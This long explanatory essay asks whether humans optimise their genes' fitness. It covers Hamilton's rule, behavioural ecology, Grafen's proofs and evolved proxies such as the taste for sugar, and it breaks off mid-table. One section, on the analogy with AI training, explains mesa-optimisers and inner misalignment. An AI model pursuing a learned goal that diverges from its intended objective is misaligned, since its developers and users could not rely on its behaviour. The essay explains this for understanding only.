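# Are humans optimisers of their genes? Evolved goals, reproduction and the analogy with AI training

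## What genes, fitness and optimisation mean here

Suppose a couple who want children have the health, money and room to raise six, but decide to have one. Natural selection shaped the bodies and brains behind that decision by favouring genes that left more copies. Biologists and anthropologists have disagreed for decades about whether it makes sense to describe such people as optimising for their genes. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) took up the question later. They also build systems through a search that keeps whatever scores well, and they want to know whether the products of such a search end up pursuing the score.

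Part of the disagreement is about facts, such as how many descendants different choices produce. Much of it comes from the words "fitness" and "optimise", which have several meanings, so whether a couple counts as optimising fitness can depend on which meanings are used.

### Genes, alleles and fitness

A gene is a stretch of DNA that parents pass to their offspring and that affects how a body develops and works. Alleles are the variants of a gene found in different individuals. People carry two copies of nearly every gene, one from each parent, and each child receives one of the two at random. A particular gene copy in either parent therefore has an even chance of reaching each child, so it leaves an average of half a copy in the next generation if the couple has one child and three copies if they have six.

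Natural selection happens when an allele becomes more common because its effects lead its carriers to leave more descendants than the carriers of another allele. The process involves no foresight. Mutation produces variants, and those whose effects lead to more copies persist. Chance also matters a great deal. In *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026) revisit a 1927 result by the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane. If carriers of a new mutation leave on average 1 + *s* surviving offspring in a population that otherwise just replaces itself, the mutation escapes early extinction with a probability of only about 2*s*. A new allele with a one per cent advantage therefore disappears about 98 times in 100.

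Fitness is the number that biologists use to sum up how well a type does under selection, and there are at least two ways to take it. Absolute fitness, as *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* defines it, predicts the change in a type's numbers. Relative fitness predicts the change in its share compared with another type. The two can point in opposite directions. Take a population with 100 copies of allele A and 900 of allele B, and suppose that in one generation each A leaves two copies and each B leaves three. A has doubled, from 100 to 200. But B has gone from 900 to 2,700, and A's share of the total has fallen from 10 per cent to about 7. The standard formula for the new share is

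*p*′ = *p* × *w* / *w̄*

where *p* is the old share, *w* the fitness of the type and *w̄* the average fitness of the population: here 0.1 × 2 / 2.9, or 0.069.

Population geneticists mostly work with relative fitness. Smith and colleagues point out that a model that assigns only relative fitness has its population size set from outside, so the population never shrinks, however badly its members do. Whether to measure success by absolute numbers or by shares of the population is disputed, and the choice matters for humans, whose population has grown to billions while some people choose to have small families.

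"What selection favours" can also reasonably mean either the type with the highest long-run growth rate or the type most likely to persist, and these can differ. Smith and colleagues consider an annual plant whose seeds can either sprout this year or wait in the soil. If every year were good, sprouting at once would always win. But if there are occasional droughts in which sprouted seeds leave no offspring, a lineage whose seeds all sprout together will eventually die out. In a simulation with good years 95 per cent of the time, the long-run growth rate of a type arriving on empty ground was highest when about 80 per cent of its seeds sprouted each year. Its chance of lasting twenty generations was highest when a much smaller share sprouted.

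### Inclusive fitness and Hamilton's rule

Counting an individual's own offspring leaves something out, because relatives carry copies of the same genes. The British biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out how to include them. Relatedness, written *r*, is roughly the chance that a relative carries a replica of a given gene by descent from a shared ancestor. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, puts it at one half for full siblings, one quarter for half-siblings and one eighth for cousins. An allele that makes its carrier help a relative will then spread if

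*rb* > *c*

where *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative raises and *c* the number the helper gives up. Biologists call this Hamilton's rule. If you help a full sibling to raise three more children, at the cost of one of your own, the sum is ½ × 3 = 1.5, which is more than 1, and selection favours the help. Two extra nieces or nephews would only break even. For a cousin the break-even point is eight. By the same arithmetic, if one member of the couple gave up five possible children for the sake of a brother or sister, that sibling would have to raise more than ten extra children before the sacrifice paid.

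*Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* puts measured values into the rule for a small bird in which some adults help feed another pair's brood. Helping lowers their survival rate by 23 percentage points, a loss of 0.0287 "genetic equivalents" (young that join the population, weighted by relatedness and counting only males). A helper's relatedness to the brood is low, at 0.16, but broods are large and help raises each nestling's chance of joining the population by about 6 percentage points. Multiplying these figures gives a gain of about 0.047 through the current brood alone, which is larger than the loss, so the rule holds.

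Hamilton's rule is based on a quantity called inclusive fitness. To calculate it, Hamilton takes the number of adult offspring an individual produces and removes the effects of other individuals' help or harm. He then adds the individual's own effects on its neighbours' offspring, each multiplied by its relatedness to that neighbour.

People often forget that inclusive fitness counts a relative's children only if they exist because of the individual's help. Suppose a woman's sister has three children, two who would have survived anyway and a third who survived only because the woman helped. Only the third child counts towards the woman's inclusive fitness, at a weight of one half. Adding up all the nieces and nephews would count the same children twice, once for their mother and once for their aunt. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding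 organismal design*, warn that sums of this kind are not inclusive fitness and can predict genetic change in the wrong direction.

This bookkeeping requires that the effects of different individuals add up. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, gives the example of an alarm call. An animal that calls shows predators where it is, and so gets less benefit from the calls of others. The benefit of a call then depends on the hearer's genes as well as the caller's, and can't be cleanly attributed to either one. Birch agrees with critics that exact additivity is unlikely in real populations, but argues that the problem nearly disappears when mutations are small. If a mutant calls with probability *q* + *δ* instead of *q*, its direct effects are proportional to *δ*, while the interaction is proportional to *δ*², which is negligible when *δ* is tiny. Hamilton thought that most adaptation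 accumulated through such small changes, and if he was right, inclusive fitness is a good approximation for most adaptation.

### Three claims in one question

The question of whether humans optimise for their genes covers three claims. The selection claim is that natural selection amounts to a search that favours some measure, such as inclusive fitness. The as-if claim is that people behave as if they were maximising that measure. The goal claim is that people have the measure as a goal, meaning that something in their minds represents it and steers their behaviour towards it.

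Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II*, draws on the work of the ethologist Niko Tinbergen, who placed strange chicks among herring gulls' own. The parents accept a stranger for the first two or three days after hatching, but drive it away by the end of the first week. Chicks become more mobile over those days, so the parents begin to discriminate at about the time when they would otherwise end up feeding unrelated young. Two species of tern fit the same pattern. Noddies that nest in trees do not recognise their young at any age, whereas sooty terns, which nest on the ground, learn to do so within four days.

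In an undisturbed colony, then, a gull treats chicks much as it would if it were maximising its inclusive fitness, so the as-if claim looks right for this behaviour. But the goal claim does not follow. The same birds will brood even the crudest imitation of an egg if certain features of its shape and colour are right. Those features seem to guide a sitting gull's behaviour. Since eggs do not stray, anything egg-like in the nest is normally the gull's own, and a bird that responded only to shape and colour would lose nothing by it.

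The as-if claim also fails when an ethologist gives the gull a dummy egg, because the gull is then warming an object with no genes in it. The selection claim still holds, because it concerns the process that produced the gull's habits, and that process took place in colonies without dummy eggs.

Biologists disagree about how readily the as-if claim follows from the selection claim. Hamilton wrote cautiously that each organism in his model "appears to be attempting to maximize its inclusive fitness", but he could prove less than even that phrase suggests. When individuals benefit their neighbours, average inclusive fitness in the population always rises. When they harm their neighbours, selection pushes towards a local peak but may overshoot it. The model also covers only organisms that reproduce once, at the end of a fixed period. Humans don't reproduce this way, though Hamilton argued that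 the principle should extend further.

Levin and Grafen defend the as-if claim for organisms in general. They argue that an animal can adjust what it does to others but not what others do to it, so its body and behaviour could appear designed to maximise inclusive fitness, but not a plain count of offspring. They also point to many field and laboratory studies that treat animals as maximisers and make testable predictions on that basis.

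Birch accepts inclusive fitness as the standard for judging whether a small mutation is an improvement. This standard does not guarantee that improvement occurs, or that it continues until the trait is optimal. That depends on how stable the environment is, how strong chance effects are and the genetics of the trait. He treats the idea that organisms optimise inclusive fitness as a conjecture to test population by population. Smith and colleagues go further and decline to claim that selection maximises fitness under any definition of fitness.

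The caution seems right for humans. The as-if claim's success with nesting birds is a reason to try it on people, but it cannot replace evidence about people. Their living conditions differ from those of their ancestors much more than a gull colony's do.

For the couple with one child, the selection claim is true of their ancestry whatever they decide. The as-if claim depends on whether a maximiser in their circumstances would have had one child, and testing that requires evidence about what becomes of children in small and large families. The goal claim depends on what the couple want. They want a child, which is different from wanting more copies of their alleles.

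### Optimisers inside optimisers

AI researchers discuss the same distinctions using terms from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching and the cap itself does none.

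The base optimiser is the outer search process, which in machine learning is the training algorithm. It keeps or discards candidates according to the base objective. If the search produces something that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, that product is a mesa-optimiser (from a Greek word for "below") and its goal is the mesa-objective. Inner misalignment is a difference between the mesa-objective and the base objective.

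Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the difference with a program trained to reach the doors in a series of mazes where every door is red. A program that aims for doors and one that aims for red things would score the same throughout training. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the trained program may competently find its way to a red object instead of a door.

Their other illustration is human evolution. Natural selection is the base optimiser, inclusive fitness is roughly the base objective, and human brains are the mesa-optimisers. People make plans, which can include building computers or having no children, whereas plants only carry out routines that selection has already tested. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny. Whether a human brain fits their formal definition is a separate question.

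They also have a term that matches the as-if claim. A system's behavioural objective is whatever its behaviour appears to optimise, regardless of what goes on inside. They note that everything arguably has one in a trivial sense, since even a bottle cap's objective could be to behave like a bottle cap. The as-if claim about people risks being trivial in the same way, because with enough ingenuity one can look back at any decision and find some quantity it maximises. The claim has content only when someone names the measure beforehand and uses it to predict what people will do.

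In these terms, the first disagreement is about whether to measure an individual's inclusive fitness or an allele's success, and whether success means absolute numbers or relative share. The second is about whether people score well on that measure, both in ancestral conditions and in modern cities. People can score well without trying to, so a further question is whether human goals match the measure or only used to correlate with it. The answers for humans may not carry over to AI, because a training run differs from natural selection in what it changes, how fast it works and who controls it.

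## The view that people behave as if maximising their fitness

In the late 1970s, several biologists and anthropologists in the United States began to argue that people behave, on the whole, much as if they were trying to maximise their inclusive fitness. The zoologist Richard Alexander made the most general case, treating customs, kinship rules and laws as largely the result of many individuals furthering their own reproduction and that of their relatives.

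The anthropologist William Irons offered a way to test the idea. People in different societies strive for different things, such as large herds, political office or a name for generosity. *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) quotes Irons's proposal that in most societies "cultural success consists in accomplishing those things which make biological success" probable. If Irons was right, herders who get the sheep they want will usually leave more surviving children than those who don't, even if they never think about descendants.

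Laura Betzig studied people at the top of the social scale, where the pattern should be easiest to see. Von Rueden and Jaeggi cite her comparative work for the claim that the reproductive benefits of status peaked in premodern states and empires, whose sultans, kings and emperors controlled access to large numbers of women. Paul Turke, who did fieldwork with Betzig on the Micronesian atoll of Ifaluk, defended counting people's children as evidence about what human behaviour evolved to do. On this view, people can behave as if maximising their fitness without having fitness as a goal.

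### Human behavioural ecology

Most work of this kind now belongs to human behavioural ecology, which studies how people's behaviour varies with their circumstances and whether that variation can be explained as maximising fitness. Nettle, Gibson and colleagues (2013), in *Human Behavioral Ecology*, describe the usual procedure. Researchers build a simple model of how much fitness a person would gain by doing A rather than B, then use it to predict either where A will be more common or how well the people who do A will fare. Fitness here means the number of descendants many generations ahead. No field study can count those, so researchers measure a proxy, such as surviving children, number of mates or calories per hour of foraging.

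The models leave out genetics and psychology. Researchers assume that nothing in the way genes work prevents the best strategy from evolving. Alan Grafen, a biologist at Oxford, named this assumption the phenotypic gambit in 1984 (a phenotype is an organism's observable traits, including its behaviour). Under the behavioural gambit, researchers assume that nothing in the way the brain works prevents the best strategy either. As Birch points out, the word *gambit* fits because these assumptions are opening bets rather than established results.

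Humans have moved into the Arctic and into cities much faster than their genes could change. Human behavioural ecologists argue that people can still behave as if maximising their fitness there because selection has favoured flexibility. By learning from experience and copying others, people find locally good strategies in places their ancestors never saw. On this account, humans evolved a set of conditional rules that produce different behaviour in different circumstances. The anthropologist E. A. Smith (2002) lists "decision rules" among the field's key assumptions.

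If this view is right, people's behaviour should track fitness in every kind of society, and researchers have accordingly studied many kinds. Of the 369 studies from 2000 to 2011 that Nettle and colleagues found in the 17 journals they searched, 22 per cent had data from foragers and 39 per cent had data from industrialised populations. Nettle and colleagues think the field's gambits have mostly worked, since simple models have helped to explain when people have a first baby, which relatives they invest in and what form of marriage they adopt.

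### Restraint and family size

A common misunderstanding is that a fitness maximiser would have as many children as possible. Suppose that a woman has *n* children, and that each survives to adulthood with probability 1 − 0.1*n*, because the same food and care have to stretch further in a larger family. An only child then has a 90 per cent chance of surviving and each of five children has a 50 per cent chance. The expected number of survivors is

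*n*(1 − 0.1*n*)

which is highest at five births.

| Births | Chance that each child survives | Expected survivors | Expected survivors who marry, if siblings also share the land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 1.47 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.96 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.32 |

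A sixth child would have a 40 per cent chance of surviving, which adds 0.4 to the expected number of survivors. But it would also lower the other five children's chances from 50 to 40 per cent, which takes away 0.5. A woman who stops at five can therefore expect more surviving children, and so has higher fitness, than a woman who has eight.

The best number of births falls further if the harm continues into adulthood. The last column shows the result if surviving children also need land to marry, and each one's chance of getting enough falls as the number of siblings rises. If that chance is also 1 − 0.1*n*, the number who survive and marry is *n*(1 − 0.1*n*)², and three births now do better than five. So a family size that seems too small when judged by surviving children could still produce the most grandchildren.

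This argument has limits. If survival is 1 − *kn*, a woman does better with one child than with two only when *k* is more than one third, and then even an only child would have a more than one in three chance of dying. Child mortality in rich cities is far lower, which is one reason why modern low fertility is the standard challenge to this view.

Fieldworkers can check whether siblings compete in this way. Nettle and colleagues describe a study by Gibson and Gurmu in rural Ethiopia, where families had once passed down land and the government later redistributed it. Siblings competed for marriage and reproduction only where land was inherited. This is better evidence than most in the field, because the rule about land changed while much else about the population stayed the same. It supports the model's assumption that the disadvantage of an extra child depends on what siblings have to share.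 Showing that parents maximise their fitness would also require evidence that parents under each system had about the number of children that gave them the most descendants.

### Men's status in 33 societies

Von Rueden and Jaeggi tested Irons's proposal much more broadly, using 288 statistical associations between men's status and their reproductive success from 46 studies of 33 non-industrial societies. They left out industrial societies to limit the effects of contraception, modern medicine and small-family norms. The studies measured status by physical formidability (size, strength or record as a warrior), hunting ability, wealth or political influence. They measured reproductive success by the number of surviving children, the number of births, child deaths, success in finding wives and lovers, or the "quality" of a man's wife, such as her age or productivity. The analysis gave more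 weight to more precise results and did not treat related cultures as independent.

Higher-status men had greater reproductive success, with an overall correlation of 0.19 (95 per cent interval roughly 0.09 to 0.31). Von Rueden and Jaeggi asked whether the link was weaker among foragers, many of whom are fairly egalitarian, but it was about the same in foragers (0.18), people who cultivate garden plots (0.17) and farmers with ploughs or draught animals (0.18). The correlation was higher among herders, at 0.29, but this was based on only 15 results and the difference was not significant. The kind of status the researchers measured also made almost no difference. This last result fits Irons's view well, since he expected routes to status to differ between societies and each to lead to more children.

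Marriage customs mattered more. The association with surviving children, the measure closest to fitness, was about 0.30 in societies that allowed a man several wives and 0.19 in monogamous ones. *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals*, which compares 90 human populations, similarly finds that the spread of reproductive success varies little with how people get their food. The paper suggests that norms of monogamy may have limited reproductive inequality in societies where differences in wealth might otherwise have increased it.

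The reproductive benefits of status also vary. *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project* reports that among the Tsimane of Amazonian Bolivia, men who win physical contests have more children within marriage for their age. So do men who win respect through skill or character, but their children are also less likely to die. Across all 33 societies, von Rueden and Jaeggi found that status was more closely associated with mating and births than with children's survival. The same kind of status can have different results in similar places. Yanomamö warriors had more surviving children than other men, but Waorani warriors did not, although both peoples live by growing crops in the Amazon.

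This supports the as-if claim only weakly, because a correlation of 0.19 is real but small. Squaring it suggests that status accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation between men in these outcomes. Some of that may not be an effect of status, since good health could help a man both to gain influence and to have children. The correlation between rank and mating success in other male primates is about 0.80, but the difference doesn't count against human maximisation. The rewards of status could be lower in humans for reasons unrelated to how well men pursue them. For instance, men may gang up on a would-be despot, or women may have more say in whom they marry.

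The larger difficulty is that a maximiser would pursue status up to the point where another hour spent on politics or hunting produced fewer descendants than an hour spent on something else, and a correlation can't show where that point lies. The 33-society study is good evidence that pursuing status generally increased reproductive success, and that the desire for status could have evolved for that reason. Donald Symons and other critics went further and argued that counting present-day offspring is the wrong way to study evolved minds.

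### Grafen's link between genes and agents

Behavioural ecologists assume near-optimal behaviour because they expect selection to produce it. According to Birch's *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, most population geneticists doubt that anyone could justify this expectation in general. Grafen has tried to prove that it is justified in a series of papers he calls the Formal Darwinism project. He wanted to connect the mathematics that describes how gene frequencies change with the mathematics economists use to describe a rational agent.

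For gene frequencies he used an equation published by George Price in 1970. Give each individual *i* a score *pᵢ* for some heritable quantity, such as the proportion of its copies of a gene that are a particular allele, and let *wᵢ* be its number of offspring. The change in the average score from one generation to the next is then

Δ*p̄* = [Cov(*wᵢ*, *pᵢ*) + E(*wᵢ* Δ*pᵢ*)] / *w̄*

where *w̄* is the average number of offspring. The covariance is positive if individuals with high scores tend to have more offspring, and negative if they tend to have fewer. The other term, an average across individuals, picks up any tendency for offspring to differ from their parents in score. If inheritance is fair and there is no mutation, it is zero.

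The equation can be applied to the population in the previous section, where 100 copies of allele A leave two copies each and 900 of allele B leave three. If the score *p* is 1 for each A and 0 for each B, the average score is 0.1. The average number of copies left, *w*, is 2.9. The covariance is the average of *w* × *p* minus the product of the two averages, which is 0.2 − 0.29 = −0.09. Dividing by 2.9 gives a change of −0.031, so A's share falls from 0.1 to 0.069, as before.

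For the agent, Grafen took a set of possible phenotypes *X* and a quantity to maximise, the maximand. A phenotype is optimal if no other member of *X* scores higher on the maximand. With relative fitness as the maximand, he proved the following:

- If every individual has an optimal phenotype, no heritable score can be expected to change through selection, and no other phenotype in *X* would spread if it appeared.
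- If everyone falls short of the optimum by the same amount, no score can be expected to change, but a better phenotype in *X* would spread if it appeared.
- If individuals differ in how well they do, every gene's frequency changes by the covariance between that gene and success on the maximand.
- If no score can be expected to change and no phenotype in *X* would spread, then everyone has an optimal phenotype.

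These results depend on strong assumptions, including that there is no mutation and that each of a parent's two gene copies has an equal chance of reaching a child. Everyone must also face the same problem, so that if two individuals swapped phenotypes they would swap fitness too. This is hard to accept for people, because some inherit land and others inherit debts. The value of a strategy also cannot depend on how many others use it. The original 2002 proof left out social behaviour, but Grafen extended it in 2006 to organisms that help or harm one another. The results then hold for inclusive fitness rather than for an individual's own number of offspring.

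### Whether populations reach a maximum

Birch accepts the proofs but objects that they don't show what behavioural ecologists need, which is that populations settle at an optimum or at least move towards one. He shows that a population can be at rest while selection still has something to act on, and that it can keep changing when selection has nothing to act on.

The best-known example is the sickle-cell allele. One copy protects against malaria and two copies cause anaemia. Where malaria is common, the population settles at a stable mixture in which some children in every generation have anaemia and others have no protection. The gene frequencies are stable, although many individuals are far from the best available phenotype. If everyone in a population instead had one copy of each allele, and this were the best combination, everyone would be optimal, but the state could not last. With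 random mating, only half of the next generation would have that combination, while a quarter would have two copies of one allele and a quarter two copies of the other.

The proofs also don't show that populations move towards an optimum. In some species, three types compete as in rock, paper, scissors, so each spreads when the type it beats is common and is then replaced by the type that beats it. Grafen's equations hold throughout this cycle, which continues indefinitely without bringing the population closer to a best phenotype. They would also hold for a population that improved steadily, so we can't use them to determine which case is more common.

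Grafen himself has discussed several of these cases, and wrote in 2008 that one cannot tell from his results when to expect optimality. But by 2014 he took them to support "a very general expectation of something close to fitness maximization". Birch thinks this is more than the results show.

Peter Hammerstein's "streetcar theory" may offer a better route to the same conclusion. He compares an evolving population to a tram that makes several temporary stops, each of which depends on genetic details such as those of the sickle-cell allele. New mutations eventually get it moving again, until it reaches a final stop where every individual does the best it can, given what the others are doing. Getting there takes a long time, and the conditions of selection have to stay the same throughout. Humans have changed their own conditions a great deal in the last ten thousand years, so specific human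 behaviours are unlikely to have reached the final stop. A behavioural ecologist could answer that selection favoured the capacity to learn what works, which has been useful for much longer than any particular way of life. They may be right, but that claim would need separate evidence.

Grafen (2018), in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, also argues for a weaker claim than maximisation, that selection is an improving process. He relies on a theorem R. A. Fisher published in 1930, which states that the part of the change in average fitness due to natural selection equals the additive genetic variance in fitness, meaning the variation that comes from adding up the separate effects of genes. Variance is never negative, so this part of the change is never a decline.

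Average fitness can still fall overall. An allele that makes its carriers steal food will spread while thieves do better than their neighbours, but once it is common everyone may be worse off. Grafen doesn't count the later decline as an effect of selection, because selection acts only on the differences that exist at a given moment. Birch counts it because selection made the thieves common. Their disagreement is partly about how to classify the decline. Whichever of them is right, a process that makes improvements by the standards of the moment may never reach a maximum, and Grafen defers the question of whether selection does.

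### When an organism counts as an agent

The philosopher Samir Okasha asks when it makes sense to treat an organism as an agent with a goal. His main condition is unity of purpose, which requires that the organism's traits evolved because they contribute to one overall goal. Some alleles break this condition by getting into more than half of a male's sperm even though they reduce his fertility. A male with such an allele has parts that serve different ends, so it would be misleading to ask what he is trying to achieve. Grafen's proof assumes fair inheritance, which excludes these alleles. The proof therefore applies to organisms that already meet an important part of Okasha's condition, and cannot show that real organisms meet it.

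Okasha and Cedric Paternotte also make a more technical criticism. As Birch reports it, Grafen's test for whether selection has anything to work on allows purely hypothetical scores. Any difference in fitness between individuals will match some possible score, even if no allele in the population has anything to do with the difference. Selection can then have "scope" in Grafen's sense while no gene frequency is changing.

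Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, argue that an organism could appear to maximise a quantity only if the organism can control it and selection favours genes that increase it. They were replying to Fromhage and Jennions, who had argued that inclusive fitness gives absurd answers when parents need help. Suppose two animals can raise two young together, but only if one breeds and the other helps. Fromhage and Jennions reasoned that inclusive fitness leaves out offspring that exist because of others' help, so the breeder scores zero, the helper scores 2*r* (where *r* is their relatedness), and every animal should want to be the helper.

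Wild and West answer that the calculation removes only the effects of neighbours who depart from the population's normal behaviour, so ordinary help still counts. An animal that switches from breeding to helping loses two offspring and gains 2*r*, which is a net loss unless the pair are clones. Inclusive fitness therefore gives the sensible answer that each would rather breed. Humans rarely raise children without help, so if Fromhage and Jennions were right, inclusive fitness would be a poor guide to what a human maximiser would do.

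### Design rather than outcomes

Wild and West, like Levin and Grafen, defend the idea of the maximising organism as a useful approximation, and point to what it has helped to explain about sex ratios, parasites and animal societies. Many defenders respond in the same way to counterexamples such as sickle cells or rock-paper-scissors, saying that they want to explain what traits are for and never meant to predict the course of evolution.

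*What's wrong with evolutionary biology?* illustrates the difference with leaf insects and butterflies of the genus *Anteos*. Both look like leaves, probably for similar reasons. Their development and the details of their evolution may have little in common, but a biologist can still test the shared reason, for example by seeing whether the animals, given a choice of resting places, settle where a leaf would be hard to notice. Imagining an agent that wants to stay hidden helps biologists work out such predictions, even without proof that the insects are as well hidden as they could be.

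Birch draws a related distinction between methodological adaptationism, the decision to study apparent design, and empirical adaptationism, the claim that selection tends strongly towards optimal organisms. He doubts the empirical claim.

The reply seems a good one for leaf insects, and it deals with most of Birch's objections to the theory. It gives less support to the view that Irons and his colleagues wanted to defend. Someone could accept that selection designed human appetites and ambitions to serve fitness in ancestral conditions and still have no opinion about whether they still do. Human behavioural ecologists expect flexible minds to find something close to the best strategy in new conditions too. Grafen's theorems can't show whether they are right, so the question depends on field evidence like the Ethiopian land study. A couple who could raise six children but have one are not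 a counterexample to the design reading, but that reading also gives no reason to expect them to have the number that a maximiser would.

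## The view that people act on evolved desires, not on fitness

Around 1990 a group of researchers, mostly in California, argued that counting people's descendants is the wrong way to find out how evolution shaped the human mind. Donald Symons's *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (1990) distinguishes adaptations, which exist because they helped ancestors survive and reproduce, from adaptive traits, which raise their bearer's fitness now. An adaptation may do nothing for fitness today, and a trait may raise fitness today by accident.

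Anyone who studies the structure of the eye's lens can see that it is an adaptation for focusing light on the retina. Comparing how many children people with good and bad lenses have would add nothing. Such comparisons can even mislead. If fever helps the body to fight infection, people with the highest fevers may still have fewer children than average, because they caught the worst infections. Similarly, the correlation between men's status and their number of children could be high or low for reasons unrelated to why men want status.

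Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, suggest why biologists mistakenly infer the goal claim from the selection claim. Natural selection favours some designs over others so consistently that it looks as if it had a goal, and some parts of the mind really do have goals. Biologists can easily confuse selection's apparent goal with the mind's real ones and conclude that organisms must be striving for whatever selection favours.

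Tooby and Cosmides also reject the as-if claim as a general expectation about people now. They argue that when present behaviour does raise fitness, it does so because present conditions still resemble past ones in the ways that matter to the mechanism behind it. They later wrote that an organism is better described as carrying out its adaptations than as maximising its fitness. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky quoted their sentence at the start of a 2007 essay, *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, which brought the idea to people who write about AI. On this view, people act on their appetites, fears and attachments, and past fitness explains why they have these desires and not others.

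### Could a mind run on a wish for fitness?

The primatologist Robin Dunbar proposed that the variety of social behaviour within a species might come from one rule, such as "maximise the number of offspring you rear to maturity", applied in different circumstances. Symons replies that no such rule could run a mind. He compares it to a chess program that consists only of the instruction "win", which would have no way to choose its first move. A forager who had only a wish for descendants would have no way to decide whether to eat an unfamiliar berry or trust a stranger.

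The comparison proves less than Symons needs. Real chess programs do have winning as a goal, along with the rules of the game and ways to search possible moves and score unfinished positions. A person could likewise want descendants and use a great deal of other knowledge to get them. So the argument shows that a mind can't consist only of a wish for fitness, but it doesn't rule out such a wish as one part of a mind. To explain why people don't seem to have this wish at all, we need reasons why selection would have favoured other desires.

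### Why selection produces proxies

Suppose a child is deciding whether to eat a piece of fruit. The effect on her fitness will appear decades later, in the number of her children and grandchildren, too late for her to use it to learn what to eat. She could watch other people instead, but the effects are too small to notice. Suppose a diet raises the average number of surviving children by one per cent, from 2 to 2.02, and family sizes otherwise vary by chance. An observer would have to compare about 40,000 people on the diet with as many who weren't on it to distinguish its effect from chance variation.

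Selection can act on differences of this size because it works over many lives. Once an allele with a one per cent advantage has escaped early extinction, it goes from 1 to 99 per cent of the population in about 920 generations, or very roughly 25,000 years. People come to like the better diet without knowing why, and nobody has to notice its advantage along the way.

Our ancestors also lacked the concept. Nobody had heard of a gene until the twentieth century, and Hamilton published his account of inclusive fitness in 1964. Selection might have produced some inner measure of fitness anyway, but such a measure would need something to respond to, and bodies have no sense organ for fitness. Symons makes this point about sexual attraction, arguing that selection could only favour men's responses to visible features that had long gone along with a woman's age, not a mechanism that detects age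 itself.

Working out fitness from its components would also take a lot of time and effort. To share a carcass according to Hamilton's rule, a hunter would have to estimate his relatedness to everyone in the camp, how much each portion would help the recipient's future children and how much giving it away would harm his own. He would then have to repeat this for every other decision that day. A feeling of warmth towards certain people lets him make a workable choice immediately.

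A feeling was useful only if it led to behaviour that promoted fitness, so a proxy could evolve only where some detectable cue reliably went along with fitness. Tooby and Cosmides define the ancestral environment by these regularities, as a statistical composite of the conditions that affected a given adaptation, weighted by how often ancestors met each condition and how much it mattered. The ancestral environment therefore differs between adaptations. The relevant conditions for the eye include the properties of light and go back much further than those for language.

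Evolutionary mismatch occurs when one of these regularities changes and the adaptation does not. Symons points out that a new environment, in this sense, is one where at least one relevant feature has moved outside its historic range, though most features may not have. Gravity and the temperature of the womb are the same for a baby in Tokyo as for one born in a foraging camp, and both babies grow the same basic anatomy. A modern city can be a mismatch for appetite but not for depth perception.

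### Sugar and tobacco

The taste for sugar is the usual example. For most of human history sweet foods were scarce, and they supplied energy that people often lacked. Someone who enjoyed sweetness would seek out ripe fruit and honey and eat more of them, without knowing anything about calories. Food energy is now cheap in rich countries, but people there still like sweet foods such as ice cream. Yudkowsky notes in his essay that a scoop of ice cream has more sugar, fat and salt than anything our ancestors ate.

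According to LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, if taste followed fitness directly, people whose diet had too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant. They don't, because the pleasure depends on the taste, which was linked to good nutrition in the ancestral environment. Symons adds that fast food may reveal more about human appetite than hunter-gatherer cooking does, much as an experimenter learns about an animal by giving it an exaggerated stimulus.

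Mismatch also occurs among hunter-gatherers. Symons cites Robert Bailey's fieldwork among the Efe of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, who had recently acquired tobacco and cannabis. About half the men and a third of the women smoked, and it obviously damaged their health. Bailey knew people who walked four and a half hours to a village, worked there for two hours and walked back, all for a twelve-hour supply. Men who smoked heavily gave up chances to earn food and goods, and men with fewer possessions were less likely to find wives.

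In Symons's view, smoking can be explained without a hidden fitness benefit. The drugs act on brain mechanisms that evolved for other purposes, and there is no theoretical reason to expect the result to be good for smokers' fitness. Someone who expects behaviour to maximise fitness, however, has to look for a hidden benefit.

### How people recognise their siblings

Kinship is a harder test for this account, because people do favour their relatives, and shared genes are what make kinship matter in selection. According to Hamilton's rule, how much help selection favours giving to a relative depends on how closely related the two are. The risk in having children together also depends on relatedness, since close relatives are more likely to carry the same harmful recessive alleles. An ability to detect shared genes would therefore have been useful both for deciding whom to help and for avoiding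 inbreeding.

In *The architecture of human kin detection*, Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007) investigate which cues people use to recognise relatives. They argue that a child can't learn which cues go along with relatedness, because she would already have to know who her relatives were, so the cues must be built in. They propose two. An older child can see her mother caring for a newborn, who in ancestral conditions was almost certainly her brother or sister. A younger child can't have seen this happen with an older sibling, but can respond to how long the two of them live together while their parents are looking after them. They suggest that the brain combines these cues into a single estimate of relatedness for each familiar person, which affects both how willing people are to help that person and how much the thought of sex with them disgusts them.

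They tested this with questionnaires completed by more than 600 people, most of them about twenty years old. Participants listed their siblings and how long they had lived with each before the age of 18. One group reported how many favours they had done each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney to each. Others rated their disgust at imagining sexual acts with a sibling of the opposite sex, or ranked 19 offences, including consensual sex between a brother and sister, by how wrong they seemed. Women's disgust ratings were nearly all at the top of the scale, so the researchers analysed only the men's.

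The table gives the correlation between years of living together and each response. The mother's care for a newborn counts as a cue if the participant had lived with the sibling since the sibling's birth and was certain that they had the same mother.

| Response | Sibling pairs | Correlation without the newborn cue | Correlation with the newborn cue |
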